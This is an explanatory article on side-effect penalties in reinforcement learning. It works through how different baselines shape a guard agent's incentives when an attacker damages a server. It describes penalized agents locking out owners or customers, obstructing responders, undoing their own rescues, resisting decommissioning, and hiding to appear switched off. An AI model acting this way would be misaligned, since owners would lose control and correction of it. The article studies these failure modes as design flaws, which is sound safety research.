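# Baselines in side-effect penalties when another actor is attacking

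## How a side-effect penalty works, and an attack to test it on

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact measure or impact regularizer, is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a reference state, called the baseline. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The baseline may be the world as it was at the start, or as it would be had the agent done nothing. The choice matters little when only the agent changes the world. When another actor is also damaging it, the baseline determines whether an agent that could stop the damage is penalized for stopping it, for letting it happen, for both or for neither.

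### The vase in the robot's path

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the shortest path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. A general penalty on change would cover all of them. *Concrete Problems* also argues that most side effects are likely to be bad because the agent's environment may already reflect what people want, so disturbing it tends to make things worse. That reason is much weaker during an attack, when leaving events undisturbed leads to an outcome that only the attacker wants.

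Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP in 2021 as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. For example, a robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase that it could have walked around. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) mentions a case closer to security, in which an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily.

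Current agents still cause side effects of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks each, involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation on those tasks. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure for successful runs drops to 4.1%. For coding agents, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" when an agent completes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls in the process.

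Neither result involves a penalty in the agent's reward. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers working with language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation. The idea of penalizing the agent for side effects and the definitions that follow come from older work on reinforcement learning.

### Reward minus penalty

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The transition rule also covers whatever other actors do, such as a passer-by, a colleague or a burglar,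 because the process doesn't represent them separately.

One action has a special role. The noop is the action of doing nothing for one time step, and Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. With sₜ for the state at time t, aₜ for the action, r for the task reward and bₜ for the baseline state, the agent receives at each step:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁ ; bₜ₊₁)

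Here d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The penalty weight λ (Krakovna and colleagues write β) sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight as separate design decisions, and most proposals fit that pattern.

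A designer can subtract a penalty for irreversible change instead of forbidding it, because some tasks require it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. An agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

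This only works if λ is about right. If it is too low, the agent does damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful, which is unsafe when its job is to guard something. Designers often start high and lower λ until the agent behaves as they want, but Lindner and colleagues warn that with a fixed step size they may skip from a weight that makes the agent idle to one that makes it harmful. It is easy to make an agent idle. In a controlled sweep, *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties in the training of language-model agents, removed the reward for outcomes and left only a penalty, and task success fell to zero on every random seed.

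### Three baselines

Write s₀ for the state in which someone switched the agent on, and N(s) for the state that follows s if the agent takes the noop. In a world without chance, the three baselines in common use are these:

| Baseline | Formula | Compares the actual world with |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | bₜ = s₀ | the world as it was when the agent was switched on |
| Initial inaction | bₜ = Nᵗ(s₀), the noop applied t times | the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start |
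| Stepwise inaction | bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁) | the world as it would be had the agent done nothing instead of its last action |

Amodei and colleagues outlined the first two baselines and noted that an agent that compares the world with its starting state will resist changes from any source, including other agents. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) later introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency*.

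The agent can record the starting state, but it needs a model to predict the two inaction baselines, which describe what would have happened if it had not acted. For a defender, this model has to include what the attacker would have done. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that when chance plays a part, the initial inaction baseline is generally a random variable rather than a single state.

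"Doing nothing" is less clearly defined than the formulas suggest. Krakovna told AXRP that toy environments usually have a noop action but the real world does not. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, a case from Amodei and colleagues, is hardly passive. An earlier proposal, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in 2017, used a world in which nobody had ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that this can differ from a world in which the agent is on and idle, since its presence alone can influence what happens. A visible guard could have this effect.

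### Measuring the deviation

The deviation measures that matter here all start from what the agent could still do. For relative reachability the building block is the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x ; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᵣⁿ

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount of at most 1. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy. In a deterministic world, this is 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 otherwise. With γᵣ below 1, a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable, so breaking a vase still causes some loss even if the agent could glue it back together. The reachability of any state from itself is 1.

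One could now charge the agent 1 − R(s ; b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues call this measure unreachability and reject it, because it hits its maximum at the first irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase then pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline:

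RR(s ; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b ; x) − R(s ; x), 0)

The sum is over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. For example, a room with two vases and a robot that can stand in either of two places has eight states. In the baseline, both vases are whole. If the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, so the measure is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only two states and the measure is 6/8 = 0.75, while unreachability is 1 whether the robot breaks one vase or both.

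Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, goals that it is not asked to pursue, and charge it for changing how well it could pursue them. Their argument is that goals hang together. Damage to expensive factory equipment hinders a great many objectives, and among them, most likely, the correct one that the designers failed to write down. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue even arbitrary goals will tend to preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In their notation, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for that goal:

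Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

They divide this by a scale, the sum of the Qᵢ(s, noop), before multiplying by λ, which makes the size of λ easier to interpret. In their environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty before division then equals the scale, and a goal worth 1 gives a net reward of 1 − λ. This is negative when λ is above 1, so an agent with such a λ never finishes the task.

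The comparison with the noop in the same state builds the stepwise inaction baseline into AUP. Krakovna and colleagues separate the two, so that the measure can go with any baseline. With G for the set of auxiliary goals and V(s ; g) for the most that the agent could achieve on goal g from state s, the attainable-utility measure becomes:

AU(s ; b) = (1/|G|) · Σ |V(b ; g) − V(s ; g)|, summed over all goals g in G

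The two formulas differ in what they sum over, states or goals, and in how they treat a gain. Relative reachability uses the truncated difference, max(…, 0), so it penalizes the agent only where the agent can achieve less than in the baseline. This is a losses-only measure. AUP is an all-changes measure because it uses an absolute value, which penalizes the agent for becoming more able as well as less able. Either treatment can be used with states or goals, and Krakovna and colleagues tried all four combinations. Later papers have continued to recombine the parts. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages only the negative changes in a set of Q-values.

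The stepwise baseline needs one more piece, because some effects arrive late. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two steps later. Right after the action the vase is whole in both the actual world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline starts from a world with the vase already on the belt, so it breaks there as well, and the agent never pays. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The agent runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues compare all steps, and replace each value V(s ; x) with a weighted average along the rollout:

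RV(s ; x) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(Nᵏ(s) ; x), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

For relative reachability V is simply R, and γ is the discount factor of the decision process.

### The two gridworld studies

Most of the experimental evidence on how baselines behave comes from two studies dating from 2018 to 2020. Both used gridworlds, which are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a tabular Q-learner, an agent that stores one number for every pair of state and action and corrects it by trial and error. Their three main environments each isolate one bad incentive. The first tests for interference, in which the agent lowers its penalty by stopping a change it did not cause. The second tests for offsetting, in which the agent lowers its penalty by undoing the effects of its own earlier action. The third tests for the indifference between one broken vase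 and a hundred. A fourth environment, which they took from Turner and colleagues, has an off switch that the agent can disable.

They ran every combination of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, in losses-only and all-changes forms where that applies. They used discounts of 0.99 and 1, except that they ran attainable utility only at 0.99 because of convergence problems. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, with random exploration fading to zero over the first 9,000. A performance score hidden from the agent measured whether it did the job safely, scaled so that the best behaviour scores 1 and the unsafe one 0. The published figures average 20 random seeds. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A score of 0 is therefore stronger evidence against a penalty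 than a score of 1 is for it, because 0 means that all eight weights failed and 1 means only that at least one worked. A designer without access to the hidden score would still have to find that weight.

Turner and colleagues used five environments. In each the agent can earn a reward of 1, and it incurs a hidden penalty of 2 on its performance score for one particular misdeed:

- pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner
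- bumping into a person who paces back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

Their main comparison is an ablation that changed one design choice of AUP at a time, using a starting-state baseline, an initial inaction baseline, or a losses-only measure. These variants were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. Model-free AUP instead learned from experience over 6,000 episodes, and they averaged its performance over 50 trials. The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions drawn at random for each trial, with λ at 0.67. They also tested relative reachability, but with an initial inaction baseline, a losses-only measure and a λ of 0.2. Because it differs from AUP in several ways, the ablated variants are better for judging the effect of each choice.

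Krakovna and colleagues also gave their agent a perfect model of the outcomes of noops. Neither study's agent has to guess what would have happened without it, which is the hard part in practice. Neither agent faces an opponent, since the belts, the pallet and the pacing person all follow fixed rules.

### The guarded server

An attack therefore has to come from a constructed example. It is easy to make mistakes when working out penalties by hand. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, recalled in the Krakovna interview that he had once reasoned through a test case and later found that he had missed part of the definition. The example here has only three states, so each line of the calculation can be checked.

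An agent looks after a server. In state I the server is intact and an attacker is at large. In state D the server is destroyed. In state B the server is intact and the attacker is locked out. The agent starts in I, where it can take the noop or choose "block". If it takes the noop, the attack succeeds and the world moves to D, which is permanent. If it blocks, the world moves to B. The noop then keeps the world in B, but the agent can still move it to D by destroying the server itself. The attack always succeeds in one step unless the agent blocks it. An attacker who adapts to the agent is a harder problem.

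The undiscounted reachability of each state follows directly:

| From | to I | to B | to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State I counts as reaching itself only because every state does; the agent cannot keep the world in I for even one step. State B does not reach I because the lockout is final. Blocking is therefore irreversible, as destroying the server is, but it makes fewer states unreachable. With a discount, the three 1s off the diagonal become γᵣ, because each of those states is one step away.

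For any baseline state b there are two things to find out. What does blocking cost, and what does failing to block cost? The first charge is λ · d(B ; b) and the second is λ · d(D ; b). If only this one step counts, the agent blocks when

r(I, block) − r(I, noop) > λ · [d(B ; b) − d(D ; b)]

When blocking and standing by are penalised equally, the agent's choice depends only on the task reward. When blocking is penalised more, the agent will stand by unless the designer rewards defence by enough to make up the difference. When standing by is penalised more, the penalty alone gives the agent a reason to defend the server, even if its task has nothing to do with it. This last case is the kind of interference that Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues wanted to get rid of. They had in mind an agent that takes food away from a hungry person or gets in a worker's way, but an agent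 that stops an attacker to lower its own penalty fits the same definition.

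## Comparing with the starting state

Under the starting-state baseline, the defender pays when the attack succeeds. In the guarded-server example the baseline is always I. By the reachability table above, blocking puts one of the three states out of the agent's reach and standing by puts two out of reach:

RR(B ; I) = (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3

RR(D ; I) = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3

The penalty is therefore λ/3 for blocking and 2λ/3 for standing by. By the decision rule above, the agent blocks whenever r(I, block) − r(I, noop) is greater than −λ/3. It will defend the server even if its task gives no reward for doing so, and even if it must give up as much as λ/3 of task reward.

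In this example, only the starting-state baseline penalizes an agent for doing nothing during the attack. The starting state is fixed, so the deviation from it includes the changes the attack makes. With either inaction baseline, the deviation is zero because the actual world matches the baseline when the agent does nothing.

The result doesn't depend much on the details of the measure. Discounting reachability by γᵣ changes the gap between the two penalties from λ/3 to λγᵣ/3, and switching to an all-changes measure leaves the gap unchanged. The penalty applies at every step, so the gap adds up. Over an unlimited run with discount factor γ, the total is λ/(3(1 − γ)), or about 33λ when γ is 0.99. A designer who looked at only one step would badly underestimate how hard the agent will work to block the attack.

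The agent also has no reason to undo its defence later, since destroying the server from B would raise its penalty from 1/3 to 2/3 per step. Experiments in the Vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues support this. The agent there earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. All penalties with the starting-state baseline performed well, and the agent did not put the vase back after collecting its reward. But an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the test shows that the penalty does not interfere with a rescue, but not whether it would cause one.

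### The sushi and the pallet

The penalty gives the agent the same motive to stop changes that nobody wants stopped. Krakovna and colleagues built their Sushi environment to show this. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square towards a hungry person after each of the agent's actions, and the person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there without disturbing the dish, or in the same number of steps by a route that passes through the dish's square and moves the dish off the belt.

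With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the dish from the diner, which gave a scaled performance of 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it left the dish alone most of the time. With either inaction baseline, every penalty came close to the best possible score. Neither discounting nor the choice between a losses-only and an all-changes measure made much difference.

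Because the two routes are equally long and moving itself doesn't reduce the reward, the agent loses nothing by taking the dish, and even a weak penalty can determine which route it takes. That probably explains why none of the eight penalty weights helped, including the lowest, 0.1. The experiment shows that the motive exists but gives little evidence of how strong it is.

A later version of the environment is more informative because the agent has to take a longer path to reach the dish. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaced the penalty with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, where each task is to reach some state. In its basic form this reward has no baseline. It falls whenever a state becomes harder to reach, whoever is responsible, so it works much like a starting-state penalty. (In the guarded-server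 example, with undiscounted reachability and all three states equally likely as tasks, the reward would be proportional to 2/3 in B and 1/3 in D, the same gap as before.) The agent that computed this reward exactly took the longer path and interfered once per episode on average, while one that estimated it with a neural network interfered 0.64 times. The first agent thus took extra time to reach the dish, although the experimenters had chosen the largest weight on the reward at which it could still do its task, which favours a strong effect.

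Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in their pallet environment, which they call Interference. Starting-state AUP acted to stop the pallet, while every other agent in the comparison left it alone, including an ordinary learner with no penalty. The starting-state variant differs from full AUP only in its baseline, so the baseline must have caused the interference. The variant passed the crate, person and vase tests, and its only other failure, on the off-switch test, involves delayed effects.

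### Attackers and customers

Turner and colleagues meant the pallet to stand for work in progress that a factory robot should not impede. Someone who saw only the gridworld could easily think that a runaway pallet was about to hit the person and that the agent was rescuing them. The vase and sushi environments are ambiguous in the same way. In both, a belt carries an object to its end, and an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the object off. Doing so counts as good behaviour when the object is a vase, but bad when it is sushi that somebody wants to eat.

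Neither the deviation measure d(s ; b) nor the decision process represents who changed the world or whether they were entitled to. Suppose the "attacker" in the guarded-server example is the server's owner, who has decided to retire it. The states, the reachability table and both penalties stay the same, so the agent now has an incentive of λ/3 to lock the owner out.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues defines a formal test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero and checks whether any policy then earns more auxiliary reward than a default policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive, whether that policy locks out an attacker or takes a diner's sushi. The test also covers penalties, which it treats as negative auxiliary rewards.

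The Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* calls this behaviour "clinginess" and attributes it partly to treating other agents as mere objects in the world. It adds that an agent penalised for what others do has reason to take precautions against them. A guard with such a penalty might act before any attack. Anyone with access to the server could one day change it, so the guard may be able to lower its expected penalty by shutting everyone out, including customers.

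One could try to correct this by giving some states more weight than others, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. But the weights might have to be extreme. In a two-state example from the 2020 paper, the world moves permanently from an old state to a new one unless the agent holds it in the old one. Holding it there keeps both states reachable, so even an agent that expects to need the new state later has a reason to hold it. With the basic future-task reward, the agent lets the change happen only if tasks that need the new state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need the old one. At the paper's discount of γ = 0.99, they must be at least 100 times as likely.

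Most researchers have given up on the starting-state baseline for reasons like these. Naiff and Goel drop it from their review after describing the interference problem, because the resulting stagnation seems undesirable in the real world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual baseline in this literature as the agent taking no action, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP, which compares against inaction at every step. The interference objection is weaker where nobody has a legitimate reason to change anything. A sealed archive might be such a place, and an agent would be right to resist every change to it.

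### After the first irreversible loss

Even there, the motive to defend can disappear. With unreachability, the simpler measure 1 − R(s ; b), both choices in the guarded-server example cost the same, because the agent cannot return to I from either B or D:

UR(B ; I) = 1 − 0 = 1

UR(D ; I) = 1 − 0 = 1

The agent receives the same penalty, λ, whether or not it saves the server, so the penalty does not affect its decision. It blocks the attack only if its task gives it a reason to.

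Here the lockout makes the starting state unreachable, but an attacker can do this too. If the attacker begins by wiping a log that nobody can restore, unreachability stays at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent does. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to protect the database from the next attack.

This saturation occurred in the Sushi experiments, where the starting state is lost no matter what the agent does. The unreachability penalty was therefore always 1, and the agent behaved much as it did without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues count this as a pass because the agent had no incentive to take the dish, but having no incentive to intervene would be a failure for a defender.

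The 2020 paper tested the reverse of an unreachability penalty, a reward for being able to return to the start. With this reward, the agent walked around a vase on its shortest path when it could reach its goal without doing anything irreversible. The reward failed in the Soko-coin puzzles, where the agent collects coins with boxes in the way. Coins disappear when the agent picks them up, so it can't return to the start after collecting the first one. After that, the agent pushed boxes against walls to save time, causing two side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle. An agent with no auxiliary reward caused just as many, while an agent with the exact future-task reward caused none in the two-box puzzle. In these puzzles the agent's own actions make the start unreachable, but unreachability compares only states, so it would saturate in the same way if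 an attacker were responsible.

In a realistic setting, the starting state may become unreachable before any attacker arrives. Turner and colleagues mention the moving hands of a clock as an ordinary change that this baseline can penalize. If the agent's description of the world includes the time, the agent can't return to the starting state after even one step. Amodei and colleagues warned that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the state is represented, which could determine, for example, whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. The description would have to be coarse enough to leave out the movement of the clock and the fan but detailed enough to include an intrusion.

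Relative reachability does better, but it also approaches its maximum quickly. Suppose an attacker destroys a group of servers one at a time, and the agent could have reached every combination of intact and destroyed servers from the starting state. Each permanent loss halves the number of reachable states, so after k losses the measure is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Ignoring any effect that blocking itself has on the agent's score, saving the first server is worth λ/2 to the agent, saving the second is worth λ/4, and saving the eleventh is worth less than λ/2000. An attainable-utility measure with one auxiliary goal for each server would avoid this decline, because each loss would count the same.

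### Switched on after the attack has begun

An agent that arrives late has a different problem, because its starting state already includes part of the attack. Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world came to suit people's goals. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world was already in good order when the agent started. Someone who deploys an agent to deal with a break-in knows this is false. They want the agent to make a beneficial change, and Lindner and colleagues note that impact penalties can discourage beneficial changes too.

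A two-state example shows what happens. In state F the server is running and the attacker has a foothold in it. In state C the server is clean. If the agent does nothing, the world stays in F, and if it evicts the attacker, the world moves to C for good. Since the agent was switched on in F, the charges are:

RR(F ; F) = 0

RR(C ; F) = (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2

The agent gets no penalty for leaving the attacker in place, but if it removes the foothold, it gets a penalty of λ/2 at every step from then on. A milder version of this occurs in the original example, where the starting state has an attacker at large and the agent is penalized λ/3 for blocking because the lockout makes that state unreachable.

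A better clean-up also incurs a larger penalty. If the world could return to F in one step after an eviction, the penalty under undiscounted relative reachability would be zero. With γᵣ at 0.99, it would be 0.005λ, a hundredth of the penalty for a lasting eviction.

The agent would also be penalized for changes made by human responders. If a security team is about to remove the attacker, the agent will receive a penalty of λ/2 per step once the team succeeds, whether or not it helped. It therefore has a motive to obstruct the team, unless doing so would lower its reward more than the penalty would, just as it had a motive to obstruct the attacker when it started early enough.

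A designer could instead use a snapshot from before the break-in as the baseline. This requires knowing when the break-in happened. The baseline would then describe how the system ought to be, which may differ from how the agent found it.

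## Comparing with a world where the agent never acted

The initial inaction baseline removes the motive to interfere, because it already includes whatever the attacker would have done anyway. In the guarded-server example, the noop takes the world from I to D at the first step and keeps it there, so the baseline is D from then on. An agent that stands by ends up in D as well:

RR(D ; D) = 0

Letting the attack succeed therefore costs the agent nothing, whichever deviation measure the designer uses.

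Krakovna and colleagues proved a general version of this in their 2020 paper on future tasks. They added a reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start, and rewarded the agent for a future task only if the reference agent could complete it too. In a deterministic world, no policy then earns more auxiliary reward than the default policy. The same holds for a penalty, because deviation is never negative and an agent that does nothing has zero deviation at every step. In the guarded-server example, the agent gets no credit for having a working server, because the reference agent doesn't have one.

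The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events, and attacks are seldom certain to succeed. Suppose the attack succeeds in the first step with probability p and otherwise leaves the world in I, and the agent draws its baseline independently of what actually happens. With undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability, standing by has an expected penalty of 2λp(1 − p)/3 for that step, because the server may fall in the actual world and survive in the baseline. Blocking has an expected penalty of λ(1 − p)/3, which is lower whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.9, the penalty is 0.06λ for standing by and 0.033λ for blocking, so the agent again has a weak motive to interfere. An agent that applied the same chance events to both worlds would avoid this, but it would need a much more detailed model of the attacker.

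The agent would also need to keep its model of the attacker accurate for a long time. After a year of service, the baseline is a prediction of what the attacker would have done during a year in which nobody resisted.

Under this baseline, an agent incurs no penalty for standing by. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a default can turn out badly, but they don't count those outcomes as the agent's side effects because the agent doesn't cause them. Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika, took the same position in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A reader thought that a baseline in which somebody dies should count differently from one in which nobody does. She replied that if someone dies and the agent was never deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact on the world. That is reasonable for a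 robot that carries boxes, but a guard has its job because people hold it responsible for what happens when it does nothing, and under this baseline only the task reward can account for that responsibility.

Turner and colleagues also suggest that the initial inaction baseline assumes the processes already under way at the start will put the world in good order. This is a problem during a break-in, when the process under way is the attack.

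### Saving the server, then smashing it

Standing by is free, but defending may not be. Under an all-changes measure, a successful block leaves the agent in B while the baseline is D, and the deviation is

(|0 − 0| + |0 − 1| + |1 − 1|)/3 = 1/3

The middle term is the intact, locked-down server, which the agent has and the comparison world lacks. The comparison world stays ruined, so the agent is penalized λ/3 at every later step, or λT/3 over T steps.

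Now suppose the designer pays a one-off reward r for blocking. The agent has three courses open to it:

| Course of action | Task reward | Penalty over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0 | 0 |
| Block, then leave the server alone | r | λT/3 |
| Block, then destroy the server at the next step | r | λ/3 |

Destroying the server makes the world match the baseline again and ends the penalty. If r is below λ/3, the agent stands by. If r is above λ/3, it blocks the attack, collects the reward and then destroys the server itself. When T is more than 1, it never blocks the attack and leaves the server intact. Raising r doesn't change this, because the agent keeps the reward whether or not it destroys the server. Lowering λ doesn't either, because the agent still gains by avoiding any penalty above zero if it can do so without losing anything.

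This is offsetting, and the agent can do it without causing the damage itself. If a second attacker arrived, the agent could end the penalty by not intervening.

The motive doesn't weaken as people come to depend on the rescued server. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, since others may have made decisions based on it. For example, customers may have moved their records onto the server. The comparison world contains no such records, so under an all-changes measure they can only increase the agent's penalty.

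In this case, offsetting destroys what the agent was assigned to protect. Offsetting is not always bad, though. For example, an agent that had to open a door can offset that by closing it afterward.

### Putting the vase back on the belt

Both gridworld studies observed this behaviour, with a conveyor belt in place of the attacker. In the Vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues, an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent earns its points when it takes the vase off the belt. In the inaction baseline, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. Many of the agents with this baseline took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt, where it broke. They lost no points by putting it back, because this environment has no penalty for moving.

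The outcome depended on the deviation measure:

| Measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | puts the vase back | leaves it off |
| Relative reachability, losses-only | puts the vase back | leaves it off |
| Relative reachability, all-changes | puts the vase back | puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses-only | sometimes leaves it off | not run |
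| Attainable utility, all-changes | puts the vase back | not run |

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to convergence problems. The exception is undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent loses no options by doing it. This measure therefore assigns no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset.

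The guarded-server example has the same exception. An agent in B can still bring about D by destroying the server itself, so it has lost no reachability compared with the baseline, and blocking incurs no penalty. With a reachability discount of 0.99, the penalty becomes (1 − 0.99)λ/3, or about 0.003λ per step, because D is one step away instead of zero. Even a penalty this small can determine what the agent does once it has its reward, because nothing then offsets it. This may be why discounted relative reachability scored 0 in the Vase environment at all eight penalty weights.

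Krakovna and colleagues count undiscounted relative reachability with this baseline among the best combinations across their environments. But this combination penalizes only irreversible changes, so a designer who also wants to discourage reversible ones, such as taking a working service offline for a day, has to use a different measure or baseline.

Turner and colleagues found the same thing in their version of the environment, which they call Offset. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving down twice, which pushes the vase off the path to its destruction. AUP with the initial inaction baseline then put the vase back, as did relative reachability, which they ran with discounting. Full AUP, AUP with the starting-state baseline and an ordinary learner with no penalty all left the vase safe, which again points to the baseline as the cause. Training error doesn't explain the behaviour, because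 both failing agents were planners that had correctly calculated that a broken vase would bring a lower penalty.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* prefers the stepwise baseline partly because it does not penalize the same action repeatedly. Repeated penalties give the agent a motive to undo a rescue. If it were penalized only once, at the moment of rescue, undoing the rescue afterwards would not reduce its penalty.

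### Paying for every step of safety

Vika responds to the problem by changing the task reward and keeping the baseline. The designer rewards the agent in every state where the task remains done, instead of once when the agent completes it. In the Vase environment, the agent would receive 1 for each step in which the vase is intact and 0 otherwise, so it would stop receiving reward if it broke the vase.

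Suppose the designer of the guarded server example rewards the agent with ρ for each step in which the server is intact. An agent that blocks and leaves the server alone receives ρ − λ/3 per step, and one that smashes the server receives nothing from then on. So the agent defends the server and keeps leaving it intact if ρ is greater than λ/3. The length of the run no longer matters, because reward and penalty both accrue at every step. With Vika's reward of 1, the remedy works in this example only if the penalty weight λ is below 3.

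The first of Lindner and colleagues' three objections is that a state in which the task is done can still contain harmful side effects. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue such states regardless of the harm. Suppose the only way to stop the attack also wrecks a neighbouring system. The agent will go ahead as long as the total penalty stays below ρ per step, a threshold the designer has raised to make the defence last.

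Their second objection is that many tasks have no state that marks completion and give rewards at various times during an episode. This seems less serious for a guard than for most agents, since a designer can give a reward at every step where the server is intact. It does apply to a guard that must catch intruders, because a catch is an event that leaves no lasting state to reward.

The remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. In state B the server is safe with or without the agent, so its owner might reasonably retire the agent. The agent would then lose ρ − λ/3 for every remaining step.

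An agent that earns ρ while the server is intact will also resist an owner who wants to decommission it, just as an agent with the starting-state baseline would. Its motive to interfere now covers only this server instead of every change in the world, which is an improvement, but the designer has still brought interference back through the task reward.

For tasks where such a reward isn't feasible, Vika's alternative is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After a rewarded block, the comparison world would therefore be one in which the agent does nothing from B on. Doing nothing keeps the world in B, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving the server alone, but it gets a penalty of λ/3 per step for destroying it, under either a losses-only or an all-changes measure. The one-off reward could not achieve this. The method assumes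 that rewards are rare and mark real achievements, because each reward makes the agent's past changes part of the new baseline. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to compare inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end.

### Idle guards and absent guards

An agent that "never acted" may have been on and idle, as in the formula Nᵗ(s₀), or nobody may ever have switched it on. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the latter. They imagine that the start signal passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty measures how different the world is likely to be if the signal gets through (X) and if it does not (¬X). One of their measures describes each possible world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in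 Shanghai, and takes the largest difference in probability:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For a guard, the choice between idle and absent determines whether deterrence counts as impact. Suppose the attacker stays away as long as he can see that a guard is on. The world then stays in I although the agent has done nothing. If the baseline is an idle agent, the attacker stays away there too and the deviation is zero. If the baseline is a world with no agent, the attack succeeds there, and an all-changes measure of what the agent could do from each state gives

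(|0 − 1| + |0 − 1| + |1 − 1|)/3 = 2/3

The agent incurs a penalty of 2λ/3 per step for being visible, twice the penalty it would incur for blocking an attack. It can avoid the visibility penalty by hiding, or by looking as if it were off, and then letting the attack go ahead.

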